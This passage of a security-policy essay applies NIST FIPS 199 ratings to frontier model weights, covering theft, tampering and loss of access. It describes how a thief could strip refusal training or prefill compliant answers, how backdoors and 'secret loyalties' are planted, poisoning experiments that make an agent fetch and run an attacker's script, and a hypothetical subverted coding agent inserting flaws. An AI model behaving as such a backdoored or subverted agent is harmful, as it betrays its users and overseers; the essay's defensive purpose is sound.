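**Intermediate checkpoints** are the hardest type to define, because their value rises during training. Even a mediocre checkpoint may save a thief much of the cost of training, since a thief with enough computing power could continue training it. The developer therefore needs a rule for when a checkpoint becomes sensitive enough to count as unreleased weights. The best rule is probably based on what the checkpoint can do, rather than its date or file name. If testing every checkpoint is too expensive, the developer can pick a cautiously early point in the training run and treat every later checkpoint as a complete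 model.

**Encryption keys** need their own type because the catalogue is easy to misread. Stine and colleagues include keys under IT Infrastructure Maintenance, which has low provisional levels throughout. The explanation under that entry repeats the rule that keys are as sensitive as the data they protect, but someone who read only the summary table could give a low rating to a server holding the keys to a frontier model's weights. Integrity and availability matter too. If every copy of the weights is encrypted and the developer loses the only key, it has lost the weights.

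### How finely to divide the weights

Stine and colleagues describe a trade-off in designing any such catalogue. Categories that are too broad make the guidance too general to be useful, but guidance for every individual element becomes unwieldy and needs constant changes.

A single information type for all model weights would be too broad, because it would include both a secret model and one that millions of people can download. If the rater chose a level to suit the secret model, the company would waste money hiding files that are already public, while a compromise would give the secret model too little protection.

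A separate type for every model or checkpoint would be too narrow. A developer may save many checkpoints in one training run, and staff would have to write and review a justification for each rating while the files kept changing. A team under pressure would also have more chances to put a valuable file under a less demanding type. Splitting a single model across types would be even worse. Developers often store a large model as many files, and although one file may be nearly useless alone, a thief who can copy it can probably copy the rest, so the type should cover the whole set.

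Dividing the types also saves nothing if they all stay on the same equipment, because of the high-water mark. Suppose one storage server holds both unreleased and published weights, with the starting levels from the table:

SC unreleased weights = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

SC published weights = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

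SC storage server = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

The server has to meet the confidentiality needs of one type and the availability needs of the other. To benefit from the split, the developer would have to move the published weights to a different system. Separating two proposed types has little benefit if they would always have the same levels and sit on the same machines.

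## Rating the harm from disclosure of the weights

NIST's catalogue and the trade secret minimum together gave closed weights a starting confidentiality level of moderate. In step 3 of SP 800-60, the rater checks that level against the harm that disclosing this model could do. The result depends largely on whether the rater counts harm to people unconnected to the developer. A rater who does would rate a model high if a thief could be expected to use it to kill someone. If only the developer's losses count, moderate is usually easier to defend.

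### The three confidentiality questions

Stine and colleagues give raters three questions to answer about a disclosure. The first is how a malicious adversary could use the information to do limited, serious or severe harm to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. A company that adopts the method can substitute itself for the agency.

The harm from stolen weights depends largely on who obtains them. A rival developer could use the model's output to train a competing model. A criminal group could use the model for fraud or for breaking into computers, and a hostile government could do the same with more computing power and more skilled staff. A thief who posted the weights online would make them available to all of these groups at once. The rater can't know in advance who the thief will be, so it makes sense to consider the most harmful use that is reasonably foreseeable. The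 harm falls partly on the developer, which loses business, and partly on outsiders, such as the victims of an attack.

Stine and colleagues then ask whether an adversary could use the disclosed information to gain control of the agency's assets, and so alter or destroy information or shut down services. A copy of the weights does not give access to anything by itself, but it lets an attacker develop attacks in private. Many companies run models as agents that read messages and files and act on them, and attackers can sometimes take over an agent by planting instructions in what it reads. Each failed attempt against a hosted model risks alerting the developer. Someone with the weights can make millions of attempts unobserved, use the model's internal calculations to guide the search, and try only the successful ones on the live service.

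The damage a thief could do by steering live copies of the model depends on what those copies can access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes AI systems with "extensive access to sensitive assets" that could manipulate how a company trains their successors. A developer that gives its own model this much access should consider whether a thief could learn to steer it.

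The last question is whether disclosure would violate laws, executive orders or agency regulations. It often would if an agency disclosed a company's weights. A violation can set a minimum rating, such as moderate for trade secrets, but this question has no scale of severity, so a violation doesn't show that the harm is severe. The argument for a high rating has to rest on the other two questions.

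### What the developer loses

After a theft, the developer still has its model, so it can keep serving customers and does not need to repeat the training. The cost of training is therefore a better measure of what the thief saved than of what the developer lost. The developer loses exclusive possession of the model, which is worth the extra profit it would have made if nobody else had a copy.

Suppose a model earns $2 billion a year in profit, the developer expects to replace it in nine months, and a stolen copy would divert a tenth of the remaining profit:

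loss = $2 billion × 0.75 × 0.1 = $150 million

That is 1.5% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The share that a thief could divert is the most uncertain of these numbers. A criminal would struggle to sell access openly, because respectable customers would avoid a stolen model and the developer could go to court. A competitor in a country beyond the reach of those courts might take a larger share, especially if studying the weights also helped it catch up on the next model.

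A theft of weights could also bring administrative burden, financial losses, damage to reputation and legal penalties, all of which Stine and colleagues list among the effects of a breach of personal information on an organization. The penalties may be the smallest of these, since the maximum fine under the Illinois AI safety act is only 0.6% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

Under the FIPS 199 definitions, the mission criterion does not support a high rating, because the developer can still perform its primary functions. The financial criterion might, since NIST never says where a "significant" loss becomes a "major" one. A small company whose value depends on a single model could reasonably claim that theft would be a major loss. So could a larger one if it expected its customers or investors to leave. For a developer with several products and a replacement model on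 the way, the commercial loss alone supports a moderate rating better than a high one.

### Whose harm counts

The wording of FIPS 199 gives some support to counting only the developer's losses. NIST bases the categories on potential impact "on an organization" and defines each level by the effect on organizational operations, organizational assets or individuals. A rater could read "individuals" as people whose records the organization holds, because the only example NIST adds to the definitions is a loss of legally protected privacy.

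NIST uses a longer list in its current control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. In its discussion of RA-3, the control for assessing risk, NIST expects organizations to consider the impact on their operations and assets, on individuals, and on "other organizations, and the Nation". When it describes security categories under RA-2, the control for categorization, it mentions only operations, assets and individuals. A lawyer could argue that NIST left out other organizations and the nation on purpose. There is also a practical argument for the shorter list, because a company can estimate its own losses but knows far less about what strangers might do with a stolen file.

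The first argument for counting harm to outsiders is that NIST requires raters to apply the definitions in the context of each organization *and* the overall national interest. The reference to the national interest would be redundant if only the organization's losses mattered.

RA-2 supports the same conclusion. In 2008, Stine and colleagues quoted a version under which agencies considered "potential national-level impacts" when categorizing a system, in accordance with the USA Patriot Act and presidential directives on homeland security. NIST's current version is substantively the same. It has organizations consider "potential national-level adverse impacts" under the same authorities, along with adverse impacts on other organizations. However, this sentence is weaker support than it may seem, because it appears in the discussion that accompanies the control. The control itself only requires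 an organization to categorize the system, record its reasons and have an authorizing official approve the decision.

Stine and colleagues call for particularly close attention when a compromise would affect the security of critical infrastructure, and their examples include "facilitation of a terrorist attack". The victims of such an attack may have no connection to the organization that lost the information.

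NIST's own examples also count harm to people outside the organization. Stine and colleagues include a sample form for the power plant that supplies a military base. On that form, the plant rates availability high partly because of "possible loss of human life", and it describes the sensor data as monitoring the energy supply for the base and its soldiers, who are the plant's customers. The catalogue's high ratings for counterterrorism information would likewise make little sense if only the lives of the agency's staff counted.

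A defender of the narrow view could reply that these examples involve organizations with a public duty. If an agency's mission is to protect the public, harm to the public is a failure of its mission, but a private developer has no such mission. This is a fair distinction, and I have found no NIST ruling on it.

FIPS 199 is better read as counting harm to people outside the organization. It makes no exception for private organizations, and a company that adopts it voluntarily also adopts its instruction to consider the national interest. A shared rating is meant to show other people how much they have at stake, so leaving out harm to them would defeat its purpose.

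The glossary in SP 800-60 sets a stricter limit by defining an individual as a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident. Taken literally, this would exclude most of the world's population. It will rarely change the result for a frontier model, because a rater who expects a thief to cause deaths can seldom say that all the victims would be foreigners abroad. The definition comes from privacy law, and the glossary lets agencies extend privacy protections to other people.

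The revision of SP 800-60 may not settle any of this. NIST's 2024 outline kept the confidentiality factors and the considerations for critical infrastructure but added nothing about whose harm counts.

### The chance of theft and the chance of misuse

FIPS 199 ratings leave out the probability of a compromise. That probability matters later, in the RA-3 risk assessment, where NIST has organizations determine both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm.

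It helps to separate the parts of the calculation that a risk assessor would make:

expected harm = P(theft) × P(misuse, given theft) × size of the harm

The rater assumes that the theft has happened, so its probability doesn't affect the rating. The probability of misuse is harder to handle because the rule excludes only the probability of the compromise itself, and each impact level still depends on what the loss "could be expected to" cause. A disaster that is merely possible therefore doesn't justify a high rating. For example, a stolen staff directory might help a murderer find a victim, but few people would rate every staff directory high.

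NIST's examples for each level describe what a loss "might" do and give no percentage, so the rater need not show that misuse is more likely than not. The rater can write out the chain of events from the theft to the injury: someone who wants to do harm gets a copy, can afford to run it, receives help that was not otherwise available, and can complete the remaining steps. If the model only repeats what any library would provide, the theft adds little to the danger.

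Harms that are very large but very unlikely are the hardest to rate. Suppose a theft would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The mathematical expectation is 100 deaths, which would justify a high rating. But in ordinary English, nobody would say that they *expected* the attack. NIST does not say which meaning of "expected" it intended. The catalogue supports caution, since it gives high ratings to information about defending against nuclear and biological terrorism, even though such attacks are rare. A developer in this position has good reason to choose a high rating, and should record the probability it assumed so that a reviewer can challenge it.

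### Why refusals and filters do not lower the rating

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is reasonable for a model that the developer hosts, but it does not help much in rating a stolen copy.

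As with encryption, the impact rating generally leaves out safeguards that would reduce the harm from a compromise. A rater should therefore ask what a thief could do with the model if its safeguards did not work. For stolen weights, that assumption is also close to reality.

Most of the safeguards are not in the weights at all. In its plans of October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse:

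- Access controls adjust the safeguards to the user, with extra checks on partners who need looser ones.
- Separate AI models, called classifiers, screen requests and answers as the model produces them.
- Slower monitoring looks for threats in completed answers.
- Staff and automated systems find and fix new "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around the other protections.

All four depend on the developer's software running alongside the model. A thief who copies only the weights doesn't get that software, and one who also copies the classifiers could choose not to run them.

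Refusal training is different because it changes the weights themselves. The developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, so a stolen copy will at first decline them too. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, because the model already has the underlying knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. The thief can also alter the model's internal calculations as it runs, or write the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If these attempts fail, the thief can keep trying, because there is no account for the developer to close.

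A developer may be able to lower the rating by making the model less capable. If it removes material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, for example, the model may never learn to help with them, which would limit the harm a thief could do with the weights. The developer would still need to test whether a thief could restore the missing knowledge with modest further training.

Tests for the rating should therefore use a version of the model without refusals or filters, and give testers enough time to find the most it can do. Otherwise the results may understate the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but a patient thief would use both techniques.

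### Capability thresholds as triggers for high

Two weight files of the same size and format can differ greatly in the harm they could do, so the rater needs evidence of what each model can do. NIST's 2024 outline makes a similar point about personal information. Lists may contain the same kinds of details, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, but disclosing a list of undercover police officers would do much more harm than disclosing a list of newsletter subscribers.

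Developers' safety frameworks are a convenient source because they already describe dangerous capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, sets several thresholds and explicitly addresses the theft of weights for three of them. The ratings in this table come from applying FIPS 199 to Anthropic's descriptions.

| Anthropic's threshold | What the AI could do | Confidentiality rating |
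|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | High |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 | High |
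| Automated research and development | Replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly help double the pace of AI progress | High is defensible, but the argument is less direct |

Meeting either weapons threshold is enough for a high rating, since a thief who successfully used such a model could be expected to cause deaths. Anthropic explained in an earlier version of its policy that the non-novel threshold matters because this capability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, with no clear reason to expect defenses to improve to match.

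The research threshold differs because faster research does not injure anyone by itself. Anthropic is concerned that it could make all the other dangers develop very quickly, and that rapid progress in some fields could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. None of the four kinds of harm in FIPS 199 describes these risks well. A rater who chooses high for this reason is relying mainly on the national interest and should say so.

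A developer can also declare that it has met the research threshold without referring to any particular set of weights. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but only the second is about weights that a thief could take today. A rater should not give a model a high rating solely because its developer has met a company-wide threshold.

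OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks with capability thresholds. For each threshold, their raters could likewise ask whether a thief with an unrestricted copy of a model that meets it could be expected to cause deaths, and whether the model being rated meets it.

A rater who borrows a threshold should record which version of the policy it came from. For example, Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026. Anthropic has also changed its promises, but this does not affect the rating, which depends on how dangerous the model is. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations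 for the whole industry.

### Models below the thresholds

Crossing one of the weapons thresholds is enough for a high rating, but a model could fall well short of every threshold in the table and still rate high. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, whereas a single expected death is enough for a high rating under FIPS 199.

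Cyberattacks are the most obvious example. A criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers may delay urgent treatment, and one who interferes with a water or power system may endanger its users. A reasonable trigger would be evidence that the model could significantly help an attacker disrupt services on which lives depend. This threshold is much lower than a global catastrophe and fits the guidance on critical infrastructure.

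Some tests provide stronger evidence than others. A written exam in virology or computer security shows what the model knows, but not whether it would help a real attacker. Researchers can test that more directly by giving one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how far each group gets. For cyberattacks, they can have the model try to break into a practice network from start to finish. Even then, a plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory, and a practice network may lack the defenders that a real hospital or utility would have.

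Developers often cannot be sure that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If a developer is unsure whether a thief could use the model to kill people, high is the safer rating, because the developer can lower the rating after better tests but cannot recover stolen weights.

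### Comparable open-weight models

If anyone can download an open-weight model that does everything a closed model can, a thief gains no new dangerous capability by stealing the closed one. On this view, disclosure would hurt the developer's business but would not put the public in any more danger.

The logic is sound as far as it goes. FIPS 199 concerns the harm that *the disclosure* could be expected to cause, and a disclosure does not cause harm that would have happened anyway. Stine and colleagues accept that some information loses its sensitivity with time, such as economic projections after they are published. If a downloadable model matches the closed one in every dangerous respect, the rater should not use those dangers to justify a high rating.

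However, the comparison has to be strict. It should cover the skills that could cause the harm, because two models with similar average scores may differ greatly in biology or hacking. Both models should be tested with their refusals removed and after some further training, since a thief could modify either model. The open model must also be available now. A rival's closed model does not count, even if it is just as capable, because its users have to get past the rival's filters and monitoring.

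A developer's newest model will often fail this test, because much of its commercial value comes from being ahead of the models people can download. The lead varies between skills and changes with each release, so a developer cannot settle the rating with a single figure for how far open models lag, in months or benchmark points. Even a short lead may matter, because a thief who steals the closed model six months before an open model catches up can spend those months using an ability that otherwise exists only under a developer's control. An older closed model is more likely to pass, and a developer could reasonably lower its rating as equivalent capabilities spread.

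The harm rating also depends on the baseline. In defining its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic compares a model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline shows how dangerous a model's capabilities are in absolute terms, so the result does not change when someone releases an equally capable open model. For theft, however, Anthropic recommends that developers show that stolen weights would not make attackers *significantly more likely* to cause catastrophic harm. That comparison naturally takes account of what attackers already have.

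FIPS 199 calls for the second comparison, since it rates the effect of a disclosure. A developer could find that a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, but that stealing it would add little because an equally dangerous model is already public. The confidentiality rating could then drop to moderate, based on the developer's commercial loss and the trade secret minimum. The developer would need to name the open model and keep the test results, because an error would leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

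## Rating the harm from tampering and from loss of access

Changing or deleting a model's weights does different damage from stealing them, and FIPS 199 rates that damage under integrity and availability. The nearest catalogue entries suggest a moderate integrity rating for closed weights and a low availability rating. The integrity rating should usually rise to high once software or equipment acts directly on the model's output. The availability rating is often moderate, but rises to high if people's safety or the developer's whole business depends on the model.

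### Broken models and altered models

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which leaves the model working but makes it serve the attacker.

Developers usually discover sabotage. If an intruder overwrites part of a weight file with random numbers, the model may produce gibberish, and users will complain within minutes. Subtler sabotage could make the model slightly less capable or more expensive to run, but routine performance tests should eventually show the decline. The developer then loads a good copy, so the harm is much like that of an outage, and sabotage alone seldom justifies a higher level for integrity than for availability. The exception is a model that controls equipment, where a bad output could injure someone before anybody noticed the fault.

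Subversion is harder to notice because the model still performs its usual tasks. An intruder could slant its political answers or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "secret loyalties", in which a future model would work toward an attacker's goals without a trigger.

A change could also weaken the model's safeguards. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that were later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then get past the model's refusals. If the model is hosted, the developer's filters and account monitoring would still work, but they do not lower the rating because they are also safeguards.

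Stine and colleagues warn that "undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many information types". The worst effects, they add, usually come when somebody acts on the altered information or passes it on, and both are likely with a model. A forged accounting entry is one false record, whereas altered weights can affect every answer the model gives until someone finds the change.

### What acts on the output

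The same hidden change can be a nuisance or deadly, depending on the setting. For example, NIST's sample form for the power plant raises the integrity rating for energy supply information from the catalogue's suggested low to high, because false data could lead the control system to take the wrong action.

For model weights, the rater can start with who or what receives the output, and whether anyone checks it first.

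| Use of the model | What happens to the output | What a hidden change could do | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company | Staff study it | Mislead experiments | Moderate |
| Chat service | A person reads it and decides what to do | Give false or slanted advice, or help with dangerous requests | Moderate for narrow uses, high if many people rely on it for medical or safety advice |
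| Coding agent with wide access | A computer runs it, often before anyone has read it | Run an attacker's commands or plant flaws in customers' software | High |
| Control system | Equipment acts on it at once | Injure people | High |

A chat service has some protection because its users can doubt what they read. That check is weak when users don't know the answer themselves, and it doesn't stop a user who wants dangerous help.

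A compromised coding agent can harm organizations that have never dealt with the intruder. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers subverting a popular coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle flaws to software whenever it detects signs of an American company or agency. Its error rate stays within the normal range. The developer discovers the change nine months later, after banks, defense contractors and government agencies have installed the flawed code, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only one compromised model and many customers. If those customers include hospitals and utilities, the rater can reasonably expect a threat to life.

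Many developers offer the same weights as a chat service and as an agent. A rating has to cover every use, so it is set by the most dangerous one. The rating for a frontier model's served weights will therefore usually be high.

If a developer plans to launch a model, its unreleased weights should be rated at the integrity level of the intended use. Otherwise an intruder could plant a backdoor while the weights had only moderate protection, and raising the rating at launch would not remove it.

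### Experiments on hidden triggers

Researchers have planted triggers in language models many times. Most recent experiments tamper with training data rather than weights, but they show what can be hidden in a model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that would make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

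Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior and followed it through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from an attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so the eventual harm need not be one they had in mind when planting the backdoor.

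One version of the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a machine belonging to the company of that name. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. After all the clean training, the success rates were:

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare string of characters as trigger |
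|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more effective, since the 92.7% figure is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% on a single try. A rate that low may still be enough for an attacker, because a popular agent handles many requests and one success can be enough to take over a machine.

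The later training did almost nothing to remove the file path backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents almost never issued the command without the trigger.

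The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of test requests, in a single training run. The success rate rose with model size throughout the range that Hu and colleagues tested, but frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody can safely extend that trend to a model hundreds of times bigger.

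*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that can find a backdoor in a model's finished weights without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior in advance. Models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat some of its training text, looks for phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behavior.

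The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other backdoors respond to context instead, and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to react only to the exact trigger.

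*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports less encouraging results on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself, and searches for it were more likely to find ordinary jailbreaks.

### What poisoned data implies for weights

These results support a high integrity rating because they show that a harmful change to a model can leave its test scores normal and survive further training. A rater therefore cannot assume that someone will notice the change before it does serious damage. A better scanner would reduce this risk, but it would not lower the rating.

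The number of poisoned documents an outsider must slip into the training data matters less for weights, because an intruder who can write to the weight files doesn't need any. The intruder can copy the model, train the copy on examples of the hidden behavior, and replace the original with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues made most of their test models in roughly this way, by further training existing models.

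A cryptographic hash can reveal a swapped weight file but not poisoned training data. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one number in it does. If a developer records the hash of its finished weights and an intruder later swaps the file, the hash no longer matches. With poisoned data, the hash still matches because the developer's own training produced the weights. During training, the developer has no fixed hash to compare against because the correct weights change at every step. Compressing a finished model also creates a new file with a new hash, which gives an intruder another chance to interfere.

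If tampering with the weights would have a high impact, so would tampering with the developer's stored training data to get the same result. Training data should therefore have its own information type, with an integrity level that reflects the models that will be trained on it. FIPS 199 fits less well when someone publishes poisoned web pages and the developer collects them as training data. The attacker has not made unauthorized changes to the developer's data, so this is arguably not a loss of integrity as the standard defines it, even though the resulting model may be just as dangerous.

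If someone plants a behavior in an intermediate checkpoint, further training might slowly remove it, as in the language-switching experiment, or leave it almost unchanged, as in the agents. A developer that intends to continue training from a checkpoint should therefore give it the same integrity level as the finished model.

### Outages and permanent loss

A loss of availability can mean either a period when nobody can use the weights or the destruction of every copy. Stine and colleagues observe that the impact level often depends on how long the information is unavailable. They expect a short interruption to usually do limited harm unless the information is time-critical.

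Most outages of an AI service do not damage the weights. A power failure or a faulty software update can stop the service but leave the files intact. For served weights, the rater should consider what users lose during an outage. The rater can usually keep the catalogue's low level for unreleased weights.

Destruction, which also counts as a loss of integrity, permanently ends access. Stine and colleagues say that permanently losing accounting, payroll or inventory databases would be catastrophic for almost any agency, because rebuilding them would take a great deal of time and money. Weights would also be slow and expensive to rebuild, though the developer would rely mostly on computers rather than clerks to do it.

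### The cost of replacing the weights

Developers rarely publish what a new model cost to train, but a rater can make a rough estimate from the amount of computation. Take a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold for a large developer's models in the Illinois act. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in large training runs, and costs $2 an hour to rent:

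chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

cost = 69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

With 50,000 chips, the run would take about 58 days. The cost falls between the older estimates that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. On the same assumptions, a model that needed ten times the computation would cost about $1.4 billion and take 19 months on 50,000 chips, or about 58 days on 500,000.

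Repeating a training run should be cheaper than the original project, because the developer knows which methods work and need not pay again for failed experiments. This assumes that the training data, code and records of the original run have survived, but an intruder with enough access to delete every copy of the weights might well have deleted those too. Even if they survived, the new weights would probably differ slightly from the old ones, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests.

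The lost business could cost more than the computing. Consider again the developer that earns $2 billion a year in profit from one model. If retraining and testing took three months and the company had nothing else to sell, it would lose:

loss = $2 billion × 0.25 + $140 million = $640 million

This loss is more than four times the $150 million the same developer would lose in the earlier theft example. Permanent destruction of the weights can therefore be worse for the developer than theft, even though theft may be far more dangerous to everyone else. The loss could be considerably smaller if customers would accept an older model for a while.

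A company that sells access to a single model could not perform its primary function for those three months, which supports a high rating under the mission criterion. A company with several good models could keep operating, so the loss might be only serious.

### How backups affect the rating

A backup would prevent most of this harm, but a backup is a safeguard, so on a strict reading the rater should ignore it and assume that every copy is gone. Almost any valuable database would then rate high for availability. NIST evidently did not intend this, because in its catalogue it suggests a low availability rating for accounting and inventory information, two of the types whose permanent loss Stine and colleagues call catastrophic.

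The suggested levels probably describe a temporary interruption. Stine and colleagues deal with catastrophic loss separately, when the agency rates the whole system in step 4. They say such a loss may justify a high availability rating for a large system, depending on the system's cost and importance rather than the levels of its information types. They also mention replacement cost as a possible reason to raise a system's overall level.

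A developer can follow the same division, first rating the weights for an outage and then asking what would happen if each system that holds them were destroyed. One group of inference servers may be easy to replace because other data centers are running the same model. But losing the system that stores the master copy and its backups could mean losing the model. The developer should rate that system as though it held the last copy, because that is when the backups would be needed. The system could then have a higher availability level than the inference servers.

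A strict reviewer might object that this approach gives the developer some credit for copies held elsewhere. The developer can answer that the inference copies exist to serve customers, whether or not they are also useful after a disaster. The developer should write the assumption down, especially if it later relies on a moderate availability level to drop controls from its baseline.

### When moderate is enough

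A moderate availability rating is defensible for served weights when customers would lose time and money in an outage but nobody would be endangered. Most users of a writing assistant or an ordinary coding tool can wait a few hours or switch to another company's model. If the weights were permanently lost, the developer should also be able to sell another model or afford a new training run without crippling its business.

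The level should rise to high if customers use the model for time-critical work and have no adequate fallback. For example, an emergency dispatch center might use it to sort incoming calls, or a hospital might use it to watch for signs that a patient is getting worse. Stine and colleagues advise agencies to record when information is time-critical and explain why. They also say that a system's level may need to be higher if many other systems rely on it, so a developer with many business customers may need a high rating even if no single customer would suffer much.

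The US Defense Department's guide to cybersecurity for AI systems (DoD, 2025) describes confidentiality and integrity as often the main objectives. It adds that availability matters too, because AI can give soldiers timely information during operations, and that the exact levels depend on the system's mission. The department categorizes systems under different rules from civilian agencies, but the same reasoning applies to a commercial model.

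Recovery targets are a useful check on a rating. Stine and colleagues describe a system rated moderate whose owner says it must be running again within four to eight hours of a disruption. They treat the mismatch as a sign that something about the system may justify a higher rating. A developer that promises customers recovery within an hour should likewise ask whether a moderate rating is right, although the promise may be a selling point that nobody's safety depends on.

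A developer may not know everything its customers do with a model. It can ask its larger customers, and it can move customers with urgent needs to a separate, more reliable deployment. That could keep the main service's rating at moderate, but the separate deployment would need its own copy of the weights.

### Copies and secrecy

Every additional copy makes it less likely that the developer will lose the model and more likely that someone will steal it. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With *n* copies:

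P(every copy destroyed) = 0.01^n

P(at least one copy stolen) = 1 − 0.99^n

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that someone steals one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3.0% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 9.6% |

The second and third copies provide nearly all the benefit. More copies keep raising the risk of theft, while the risk of total loss is already tiny. The percentages are invented, and real copies are not independent. An intruder with one administrator's stolen password might be able to delete all ten, so two copies under separate control can be safer than ten under the same account.

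The age of backups matters as well as their number. If a developer replaces its backups every month and discovers tampering after nine months, as in the coding agent story, every backup may contain the altered weights. The developer needs to keep at least one older copy that nobody can overwrite.

Encryption eases the conflict, because a thief who takes an encrypted backup gets nothing useful without the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. The developer then has the same problem with the key, which it must neither lose nor leak. It can divide the key among five people so that any three can restore it. The developer could then still recover the key if two of them left the company or lost their parts, and a thief would need to obtain three parts.

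Inference servers are harder to protect with encryption because they have to decrypt the weights to use them. Adding a data center in another region may keep the service running through a local disaster, but it also creates another place where a thief could find usable weights. A developer whose model rates high for confidentiality and only moderate for availability has good reason to use fewer sites and accept an occasional longer outage. If both levels are high, the developer will need the extra sites and have to protect each one as strictly as the first.

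## Combining the ratings, approving them and revising them

After rating its weights for each objective, a developer rates the systems that hold them, which is step 4 of SP 800-60. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to make sure that the right person approves the result and that somebody notices when it is out of date. Federal auditors have found agencies failing at both.

### One developer with three models

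The sample form that Stine and colleagues fill in for the power plant records all four steps on one page. It gives the system's name and mission, followed by a row for each information type. Each cell shows the provisional level and then the adjusted one, so "L / H" means the rater started at low and ended at high. The rater also records the reason for any change. The last lines give the system's category and overall level.

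Suppose a developer keeps three models on one storage cluster. Model 1 is old, and anyone can download it. Model 2 is newer, and businesses use it through an interface to draft and summarize documents. Model 3 has just finished training, and the developer plans to launch it as a coding agent. In tests where it did not refuse requests, Model 3 crossed Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, which means it could significantly help people with only basic technical training make such weapons.

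The completed form might look like this. The models are invented, and the ratings are an unofficial application of NIST's rules.

System name: model storage cluster

Mission supported: research, customer service and public release of models

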